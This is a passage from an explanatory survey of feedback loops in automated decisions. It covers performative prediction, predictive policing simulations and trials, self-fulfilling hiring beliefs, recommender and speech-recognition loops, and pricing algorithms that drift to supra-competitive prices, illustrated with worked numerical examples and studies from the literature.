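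Retraining therefore also harms the weaker group, even though the forecasts are perfectly accurate on average. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the stable point may be unfair as well as suboptimal. In this example, searching for the optimum would make the unfairness worse, because the loss measures only how well the school predicts results, not how many students fail. A school that wanted more students to pass would need a different objective.

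*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives similar examples from online platforms. A video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, because this makes their audiences easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos to increase the time people spend watching.

### Performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how much it can change people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data with a single action. For a video platform, this could be the largest average change that a new recommendation rule could cause in the time viewers spend on some type of video.

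"Performative Power" proves that when a firm trains a model in the ordinary way on existing data, the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. A firm with no such power can't do better than to learn from the data it has. A firm with a lot of power may profit from steering people's behavior, but the result gives only an upper limit on the gain.

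In one theoretical model, people change their behaviour only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A monopoly then has the most power to steer people, especially if it can treat each person differently. Alternatives reduce that power, and if two firms offer perfectly substitutable services, neither has any. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, so competition probably reduces steering in practice without eliminating it.

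An investigator can estimate a lower limit on this power without knowing how the firm's algorithms work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a browser-extension experiment in which consistently ranking the first search result lower reduced its traffic by up to 66%. They then imagine a shopping-comparison site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of whom arrive when it ranks in the top two results. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result and, to be cautious, use the smaller effect for both. Google can then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Some of these figures are assumptions, so the estimate only illustrates the method. Even an actual measurement would show only how far Google could steer people, not whether it does so or whether they would be worse off.

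### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers models with limited influence, but the most popular platforms may have a great deal. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still recover something useful if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal. In his main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. The average watch time is

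a × quality + b × prediction,

where a and b are the strengths of the two influences. With a squared loss, retraining replaces each prediction with this average.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the platform's prediction has nine times the weight of quality. The predictions still converge to each video's quality, because every round removes 10% of the remaining error. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original error is left.

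If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. For example, if a is 1, b is 2, and two videos have qualities of 4 and 2, the only performatively stable predictions are −4 and −2. Watch times can't be negative, and these predictions also rank the videos in the wrong order. Retraining moves the predictions away from these values, so a model can be performatively stable without being a stable fixed point.

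Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions, which in effect divides each new prediction by a constant. Suppose the platform divides by 5 and starts by predicting 0 for the better video and 10 for the worse one. The next predictions are 0.8 and 4.4, then 1.12 and 2.16. After four rounds they are 1.30 and 0.91, so the better video ranks first. They converge to 1.33 and 0.67, which are in the same ratio as the videos' qualities.

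However, these predictions are far too low. People watch the first video for 6.67 minutes on average, five times as long as the platform predicts. Retraining with a penalty recovers the ranking and the proportions but not the watch times. The ranking may be enough for a platform that only needs to decide which video to display first, but a bank that sets interest rates needs the actual probability of default.

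If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the right proportions for any positive b, unless they start exactly opposite to the stable signal. Convergence takes longer when the platform's influence is stronger.

The ranking can be wrong if the platform's influence differs between videos. Suppose prominent display does nothing for the video of quality 4, while the video of quality 2 has an eye-catching title that gives it a b of 3. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 4/5 = 0.8 and 2/(5 − 3) = 1, so the worse video ranks first. Such differences seem likely on real platforms. Hardt's analysis allows for them, and he shows how to estimate each video's b from how its prediction changes between rounds, as long as b stays constant. His results also assume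 that every kind of video keeps attracting some viewers, however low its prediction.

Retraining can recover the stable signal perfectly and still not rank videos by quality. The stable signal is the part of people's behaviour that doesn't depend on the platform's predictions. If people click on alarming titles wherever they appear on the page, the retrained model will rank videos with alarming titles first.

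## What have feedback loops done in policing, lending and recommendation?

Police forces, lenders and online platforms use software that learns partly from the effects of its own decisions. Most of what is known about these feedback loops comes from simulations, in which researchers choose how people respond. Researchers have also run a field experiment in policing, but it couldn't answer every question from the simulations.

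### How patrols create records

A police database contains only the crimes that police know about. Residents report some of them, and officers discover others, but only where they patrol. If software sends patrols wherever the records show the most crime, officers discover more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send patrols back.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac studied predictive policing using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software. In 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use from a national health survey and found it much more evenly spread. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 to see which places it would flag. It would have targeted Black residents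 at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

No patrol ever followed these flags, and flagging a place didn't change the records, so this part of the study contained no feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm then became more and more confident that most crime occurred in the places it was already targeting. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this second result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the records had been representative at first, the extra crimes would have made them unrepresentative.

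### A patrol guided by an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. One officer patrols two districts, A and B. Each morning she draws a ball at random from an urn of A-balls and B-balls, goes to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same kind. A's share of the balls represents the software's estimate of A's share of crime, and it is also the probability that she goes to A.

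Suppose the two districts have equal crime, so the right share for A is one half, and the urn starts with one ball for each district. The first recorded crime is in A with probability ½. If it is, the urn then contains two A-balls and one B-ball, so the second is also in A with probability ⅔. The chance that both are in A is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. By symmetry, the chance that both are in B is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one in each. So A is equally likely to have 0, 1 or 2 of the first two records.

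Likewise, after 100 records, A is equally likely to have any number of them from 0 to 100. The patrol share converges with probability 1, but its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. That limit is within 0.1 of the right share only 20% of the time.

The officer never discovers that the districts have the same crime rate because the urn records crimes but not patrols. In the example of incomplete learning, the gambler abandoned the better slot machine but did compare average payouts per play. If the police divided the crimes discovered in each district by the number of patrols there, both districts would show the same rate in the long run, provided that both kept getting some patrols.

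Starting with more balls makes the limit less random. With ten for each district, a district's patrol share settles between 40% and 60% about 63% of the time. But a long history also preserves any bias it contains. Ensign and colleagues took starting numbers from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, which had 609 and 379. If crime were equal in the two districts, the first one's patrol share would still usually settle within 3 percentage points of 62%, its share of the old records.

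### When one district has slightly more crime

If a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead converges to 100%. When B has a share s of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s)),

which is always greater than s, except when s is 0 or 1. At s = 50%, B gets 52.4% of the new balls, and at s = 52.4% it gets 54.8%. The right share isn't a fixed point, so the urn moves away from it, just as the heating loop moved away from 20 degrees.

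The theorem describes only the limit, which can take a very long time to reach. If each district starts with 100 balls, B's share typically reaches 60% only after about 14,000 new records. At one patrol a day, that would take more than 350 years. The process is much faster when the software discards old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimated drug-use incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day for the two Oakland districts, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. In simulations of 1,000 days, its share approached 100%.

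Crimes that residents report make the error much smaller, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in "Runaway Feedback Loops" implies that the first district's share settles at about 60% instead of 56.7%. But this assumes that residents of both districts report the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which reporting rates differed between districts. The software predicted fewer hot spots where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the actual crime rate.

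### Correcting the urn

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to ignore some of the discovered crimes. When the officer discovers a crime, she draws a second ball and records the crime only if this ball names the other district. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and the two districts have equal crime rates. She discovers nine crimes in A for every one in B, but she records only 10% of those in A and 90% of those in B, so the recorded crimes are equal (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the corrected urn converges to the right share for the higher-crime district, 52.4%.

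The same filter works on PredPol's algorithm, which needs no changes. In 300 simulated one-year runs, patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter but fluctuated around the right value with it, though still with a lot of noise.

The correction discards most of the data from heavily patrolled districts. It also assumes that officers discover crime at a rate that matches the true rate in each district. If they search people more aggressively in A, they will discover more crime per patrol there, and the filter can't separate that effect from a real difference in crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail if the assumption is false.

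### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested the kind of algorithm that Lum and Isaac later simulated. Each day, officers got a map with 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a crime analyst chose the areas. Which of the two was used each day was picked at random, and the officers didn't know which it was. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analyst's days.

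They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were also about the same. The marked areas had roughly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm's areas also had more reported crime. In the Southwest division, for example, the algorithm's areas had 208 arrests and 1,937 crimes, or 10.7 arrests per 100 crimes, while the analysts' areas had 102 arrests and 993 crimes, or 10.3 per 100.

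This evidence from real patrols counts against the claim that the algorithm's maps made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but it doesn't show that the arrests were unbiased. If the algorithm and the analysts both sent officers to over-policed streets, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also note that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

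The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. A loop gradually changes the records, but the algorithm and the analysts alternated in the same divisions, so crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days could also influence the analysts' later choices. Any distortion that built up would affect both. Semsar and colleagues note that the analysis didn't cover long-term feedback.

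The Los Angeles algorithm also used different data from the Oakland simulation. It predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, while the Oakland records concerned drug crimes, which police mostly find themselves. The two results are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if software learns from arrests or from crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

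The Markup (2021) notes that few independent studies of predictive policing software exist because vendors haven't published their raw data. It also notes that PredPol's founders did the Los Angeles research themselves.

### A comparison with older methods

Without predictive software, police would still have to decide where to patrol, often using the same records. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime has been densest. They used real crime records to simulate 300 days in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They assumed each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, and in four of their eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

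Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its advantage may not last, because by the final day a hot-spot method that used a year or more of data was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing amplified bias faster, although one measure, the gap in police presence, usually changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used one month of data.

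In some settings, the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. Such a loop amplifies whatever differences are in a city's records, so a simulation of one city is a poor guide to which neighbourhoods another city would over-police.

### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Governments are still investing in these systems. The British government plans to have a real-time map that predicts crime across England and Wales by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. In January 2026 it also announced a registry of the AI tools that police use, which will describe how forces checked each tool before using it (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, 2026). These checks are useful, but they can't detect distortions caused later by the patrols a tool directs.

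Since February 2025, the European Union has banned predictions of criminal risk based solely on profiling people, according to Mondaq's *Global Privacy Watchlist*. The ban may not cover software like PredPol, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The United States has no consistent national rules on police use of AI, and state rules are limited and uneven, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

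### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. Decisions about jobs, loans and university places can also change the people they concern. In 1993, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described how an employer's false belief about a group can become true by discouraging the group's members from acquiring skills.

Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to an applicant. Training for it costs between $0 and $10,000, depending on the person, with all costs in that range equally common. The employer can't observe training directly, so she uses a test. Trained people pass clearly 40% of the time, untrained people fail clearly 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. She hires everyone who passes clearly, and hires those with unclear results only if they are at least 75% likely to be trained.

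If an employer believes that 80% of a group is trained, she calculates that a member with an unclear result is 92% likely to be trained, so she hires him. Trained members are then certain to get the job, while untrained members have a 20% chance. Training is therefore worth $8,000, so 80% of the group trains, as she believed.

If she believes that only 40% of the group is trained, an applicant with an unclear result has a 67% chance of being trained, and she rejects them. Trained members then have a 40% chance of getting the job, and untrained members have no chance. Training is therefore worth only $4,000, so 40% of the group trains, which makes this belief correct too.

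Two groups with identical abilities can therefore end up with training rates of 80% and 40%. Even if the employer's low opinion of the second group was false at first, it is accurate by the next generation, and she will see it confirmed in her hiring records. Like a performatively stable model, her belief fits the data that results from acting on it.

Both outcomes are stable, and which one is reached depends on whether the employer's belief starts above or below 50%. A temporary intervention can therefore have a permanent effect. If the government pays $1,500 towards training for each person in the second group, 55% of the group will train even while the employer rejects unclear results. Once she notices, she starts accepting them, and the training rate rises to 95%. When the subsidy ends, the rate falls to 80% and stays there.

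Lydia Liu and colleagues studied an algorithmic version in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020, summarized by Microsoft Research). In their model, an institution keeps updating its selection rule to fit the current population, and the test score that indicates a qualified person can differ between groups. For example, suppose qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another. A university that starts with a cut-off of 1400 rejects some qualified students from the first group, so fewer students in that group bother to become qualified. The university then sees fewer qualified students with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises the cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group even more.

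Liu and colleagues found that when no single rule is best for every group, there tend to be several stable rules, each favouring a different group. Subsidizing the cost of becoming qualified raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate at equilibrium, but using a separate rule for each group sometimes made things worse. This can happen with the employer's test. Suppose her two groups are the same size and she judges everyone by the overall training rate of 60%. She then hires people with unclear results from both groups, and both groups end up with a training rate of 80%. If she judges each group by its own record instead, the second group's rate stays at 40%.

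These are theoretical results, with some experiments on partly simulated data. They explain how such a trap could arise, but not how common it is among real employers or lenders.

### Users who leave

People can also respond to a bad decision by leaving. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) studies this response. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) illustrates it with speech recognition, which often works less well for non-native speakers. If these speakers stop using a product, it gets less data from them, so its next version may serve them even worse.

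In a small model of where this can lead, a speech recognizer has a single setting, whose ideal value is 0 for one accent and 1 for another. Each user's error is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal value. Retraining on the current users therefore sets it to the second accent's share of users. Each month, 100 new speakers of each accent join, and each group loses 9% of its users for reasons unrelated to the error, plus a further fraction equal to the group's error.

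If the two groups are equal in size, the setting is 0.5, both have an error of 0.25, and each has about 294 users. This fixed point is unstable. If the second group becomes slightly smaller, the setting moves away from that group's ideal value, more of its members leave, and the difference in size grows. The loop settles with 1,000 users in the first group and 111 in the second, even though equal numbers join every month. The first group's error is then 0.01 and the second's is 0.81.

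The company's own figures improve. The average error among current users falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the number of users nearly doubles. But 90% of the second group leaves every month. The company would see the problem if it measured errors among people who had left, or compared how long users with different accents stayed.

### Recommendations

A recommender that learns from clicks has much the same problem as the patrol, because people can't click on videos they never see. Suppose a platform shows cooking and music videos in proportion to a viewer's past clicks on each, and she clicks on 11% of the cooking videos and 10% of the music videos she sees. These are the same numbers as in the urn with unequal crime, so in the long run she will see only cooking videos, although she likes music almost as much.

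*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) reports related errors in more detailed simulations. Simulated users chose among recommended items according to preferences the recommender didn't know, and the recommender kept retraining on their choices. Its recommendations became inaccurate, and the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. As in the urn with equal crime, popularity was a poor guide to users' preferences. A different training method made the recommendations more accurate and more stable.

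There is evidence for parts of this loop. The browser-extension experiment on search results showed that what a platform displays affects the clicks it later learns from. Lum and Isaac describe another case, Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It reported too many cases from 2011 to 2014, and many people blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. The case shows how a recommender can distort data that another system relies on, although the loop wasn't complete because the flu estimates apparently didn't affect the suggestions.

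### Five kinds of loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and classified the loops by what the decision changes. They simulated each kind of loop in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In most simulations, the first group was more interested than the second in the item the system could recommend.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Result in the simulated recommender |
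|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | A group that lenders often reject stops applying | The second group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | A loan changes a borrower's ability to repay | The two groups' interests move further apart |
| Feature | The recorded information about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against the second group disappears |
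| Model | Which cases become training data | A lender sees repayments only on loans it made | Predictions become accurate quickly for the first group and slowly for the second |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions match clicks but not users' real interests |

In the feature loop, both groups were equally interested in the item, but the system's records initially understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks accurately reflected what users wanted, and after 50,000 steps the bias was gone. The model loop also eventually became accurate for the second group. In this loop, the system learned only from users to whom it recommended the item, but random errors in its records occasionally led it to recommend the item to members of the second group, and it learned from their responses.

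More data didn't help in the outcome loop. Users became more likely to click on the item if the system recommended it and less likely if it didn't. The system started without any bias, but because it learned to predict these clicks correctly, its estimates of users' real interest settled about 0.2 too high for users who got the recommendation and 0.2 too low for those who didn't.

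## Can pricing algorithms each settle on a sensible price and still harm buyers?

In the loops described so far, one system learned while people reacted to it. When competing sellers all use pricing software, each program learns from sales that depend on the other programs' prices. The programs may settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own. Another set of choices may still be better for every party. The definition also leaves out anyone affected by the choices who doesn't make one.

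### Two roads

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads to the same town. The first always takes 1 hour. The second takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 36 minutes if 60% do. The second is faster as long as anyone is on the first, so drivers keep switching until they are all on the second, which then takes 1 hour. No driver can save time by moving back, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

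If half the drivers used each road, those on the first would still take 1 hour and those on the second would take 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes. Nobody would be worse off than at the equilibrium, and if the drivers took turns, they would all be better off. But this arrangement isn't stable, because anyone on the first road could save half an hour by switching.

In a road network, the price of anarchy is the average travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average travel time. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. It can be much higher if congestion sets in suddenly. If the second road's travel time in hours is the tenth power of the share of drivers on it, every driver still takes that road and spends 1 hour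 on it, but the best arrangement averages 17 minutes.

The same limit holds for drivers who are still learning, provided they have "no regret". This means that in the long run, no driver's average time is longer than it would have been on the best single route. Several simple learning rules guarantee this, whatever the other drivers do. To see why the limit holds, let x be the traffic on a road on some day, c(x) its travel time, and y its traffic under the best arrangement. For the road networks in the theorem,

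y·c(x) ≤ y·c(y) + ¼·x·c(x).

When we sum this inequality over all roads and average it over all days, the left side becomes the total time the drivers would have taken if each had always used the route assigned to them in the best arrangement. Because the drivers have no regret, their actual total is no higher than that. The actual total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of the actual total, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best total, even if traffic never settles.

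The guarantee covers only the drivers' time, not the noise for people who live beside the second road. In a market where sellers choose the prices, such a guarantee would likewise leave out the effect on buyers.

### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + q units when she charges p and her rival charges q. Her revenue, p(10 − 2p + q), is highest at p = (10 + q)/4. If both sellers follow this formula, each charges 3.33 (the Nash price), sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2.

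If the sellers set prices together, as a monopoly would, they would each charge 5, sell 5 units and earn 25. So both sellers, like the drivers, would prefer another outcome to the equilibrium. But buyers are better off at the equilibrium, because at the monopoly price they would pay 50% more and get 25% less.

The price of 5 isn't an equilibrium in a single round, because a seller who cuts her price to 3.75 while her rival stays at 5 earns 28.1 instead of 25. Over many rounds, it can be an equilibrium if both sellers expect any cut to start a price war. The seller who cuts gains 3.1 once, then loses 2.8 in each later round at the Nash price. Two rounds of this are enough to make the cut unprofitable, unless the sellers care much less about future earnings than present ones.

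### Programs that learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs would find such high prices by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and stored both sellers' prices from the previous round. They chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often.

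The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an action in a given state always has the same probability of producing each result, and a rival that is still learning changes those probabilities. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked for convergence by observation, stopping a run when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds.

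Nearly all runs converged to high prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit at the Nash price and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs' average profit was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration schedule in a large grid. In the main setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to the old price after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs that had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, charged prices much closer to the Nash price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, with each keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut.

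### Do the programs really punish price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. They found similarly high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival nearly always responded with a cut as well. No known human cartel has punished price increases, although one could in theory.

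There may be a simpler explanation. In 89% of the pairs, all 225 combinations of past prices eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so these programs would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. The return shows that the high prices are stable, but not that a threat keeps them high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible strategy against each program's rival, with the rival's learning switched off. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy. Cutting the price for one round doesn't raise profit, but a longer departure usually does. The programs never discovered this because they had stopped experimenting, like the gambler who abandoned the better slot machine. For five pairs trained under rules closer to the original ones, the possible gain was 10.4%.

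The high prices also depend on the simulation's settings. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when they let the programs choose among 200 prices instead of 15, and from 0.67 to 0.13 when they paired programs from different runs. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, but their programs partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), random variation in when programs update their prices can also reduce collusion.

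The most serious practical objection may be that the programs learn too slowly. Calvano and colleagues report that, with typical settings, their programs needed about 850,000 rounds to converge, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about 20 months at one a minute. They also report that prices start to rise much earlier, but *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to the firms. Real firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but the results from mixed pairs suggest that little of what a program learned there would carry over to a new rival.

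### Sellers who ignore their rivals

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study a much simpler method, which they consider closer to what firms use. Each seller first tries a range of prices at random. She then fits a straight line to her own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most if the line were correct, adds the result to her data, and repeats. This method is called estimate-then-optimise, and the model is misspecified because the line leaves out the rival's price.

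Suppose both sellers in the example charge 3 and sell 7 units each. If one of them raises her price to 4 alone, her sales fall to 5, but if both raise their prices to 4, her sales fall only to 6, because some buyers who would have gone to her rival stay with her. Since she looks only at her own prices and sales, she concludes from the joint increase that an extra dollar loses her one sale. She then estimates her demand as 10 − p, and the price that earns her the most under that estimate is 5, the monopoly price.

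Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The seller attributes an effect to her own price that comes partly from something she left out. If the two sellers' past prices vary equally and have a correlation of r, each seller's line has a slope of −2 + r instead of −2. The only price that both would then keep charging is 10/(3 − r), which is 3.33 when r is 0, 4 when r is ½, and 5 when r is 1.

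### Why the prices stay correlated

The sellers choose their trial prices independently, so the correlation is close to zero at first. If both experiment around 3, each seller's first calculated price is 3.25, the best response to 3. Both charge it in the same round, so both records show an increase in that round and the correlation becomes positive. Demand then looks less sensitive to price, so both sellers charge more in the next round and the correlation rises again.

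Suppose each seller starts with 100 trial prices that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring random variation in sales, her next five prices are 3.25, 3.30, 3.37, 3.47 and 3.60. The tenth is 4.53, and later prices approach 5.

If the sellers instead experiment around 4, their first calculated price is 3.5, the best response to 4. Both cut their prices at the same time, which also makes the correlation positive. The bias pushes their next prices back up, to 3.66 and then 3.72. When the correlation reaches ½, the calculated price equals the average of their past prices, so they stop changing it. With 100 trial prices, they stop slightly below 4, and they stop closer to 4 if the trial prices vary less.

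Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation doesn't fade as data accumulate. Suppose both sellers are charging less than their own past averages. Before either seller could become the first to rise above her average, her price would have to reach it while her rival was still charging less than his. At that moment, her new data don't change the slope of her line. But her rival's average price is still falling, which takes sales from her and lowers the line, so her price can't rise above her average. The two sellers therefore stay on the same side of their averages, and each new pair of prices adds to the correlation or leaves it unchanged. The same argument works in reverse when both charge more than their averages.

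### The conditions of the theorem

Baek and colleagues show that when sellers experiment around the same average price, prices stay at that average if it is between the Nash price and the monopoly price. If the average is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, prices go to the monopoly price. In the example, sellers who start around 4 stay at 4, but those who start around 3 end at 5, so buyers do worse when sellers start by trying low prices.

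This result assumes linear demand, identical sellers, independent trial prices, and a cap on prices. In this example, the model allows a cap of at most 5, the price at which a seller would sell nothing if her rival gave the product away. The result describes the limit as the trial prices vary less and less and the sellers continue for a very long time.

A more general theorem covers sellers who start from different averages. Prices end above the Nash price if both sellers' trial averages are above their best responses to each other's average, or if both are below. Averages of 4 and 4.5 meet this condition because they are above the best responses, which are 3.63 and 3.5. Averages of 3 and 4.5 don't, because 3 is below the best response to 4.5, while 4.5 is above the best response to 3. With these demand figures, if the sellers draw their averages at random from a common range around the Nash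 price, the chance of meeting the condition is at least 37.5%.

With less data, chance affects the outcome more. In one set of simulations, sellers tried 100 prices around an average just below the Nash price. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. When the trial prices varied more, the final prices were closer to the Nash price, because more of each seller's data came from independent changes.

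Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, using an existing model of what tenants want and treating each of 801 representative apartments as a separate firm. From most of the starting rents they tried, the median rent ended above the Nash level. In a separate test, rents were already above it after five rounds of calculated prices. The simulation shows what this pricing method could do to rents, but it can't show whether software has already raised them, because the landlords' costs were chosen to make Boston's actual rents the Nash equilibrium.

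### Experiments that lead back to the Nash price

Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices can still reach the Nash price if they keep experimenting. In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026), each seller varies her price slightly around a base price, fits a line to the results, moves the base price partway towards the best price according to that line, and starts a new round of experiments. If the sellers' experiments are independent and demand meets certain stability conditions, prices converge to the Nash price.

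The sellers differ mainly in the data they use. Light and Wang's sellers estimate demand from the latest batch of experiments, during which base prices stay fixed. Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting and keep all their old data, including the rounds in which both prices rose or fell together. In the example, independent experiments give each seller the correct slope of −2, so both prices move to 3.33.

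If the experiments are correlated, the bias returns. With equal variation and a correlation of ½, the two sellers would again end at 4. Light and Wang point out that experiments can be correlated even if sellers don't coordinate. For example, a software company may update many clients' prices on the same schedule, or a shopping platform may hold a sale that changes many prices at once. The bias disappears if every seller observes all her rivals' prices and includes them in her estimates. If sellers observe only some rivals' prices, their own prices can fall below the Nash level, as in one of Light and Wang's examples.

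The no-regret condition that limits the drivers' losses doesn't reliably protect buyers. Baek and colleagues cite a proof by Bichler and colleagues that some no-regret rules lead to the Nash price when all sellers use them. They also cite Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who showed that prices end above the competitive level if one seller uses any no-regret rule and the other responds to it nearly optimally.

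### Evidence from fuel, online shops and rents

The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who looked at places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station understand its own customers, we would expect margins to rise when one station adopted it too. The pattern suggests that the programs affected each other, but it doesn't show whether they punished price cuts, made biased estimates or did something else.

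Pricing software is also common online. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. *Who Leads and Who Collects* mentions later work by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement.

Rents are harder to interpret. Baek and colleagues list a 2024 study of American apartments by Calder-Wang and Kim among the growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices. But software can raise rents in two ways. It may help landlords coordinate, or it may raise rents sooner when demand grows. Comparing rents before and after landlords adopt the software can't separate the two without a model of what landlords would have charged if they had been competing.

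### The lawsuits over rent-setting software

The main legal cases concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, accusing them of using the software to collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The class covers people who rented from landlords using the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

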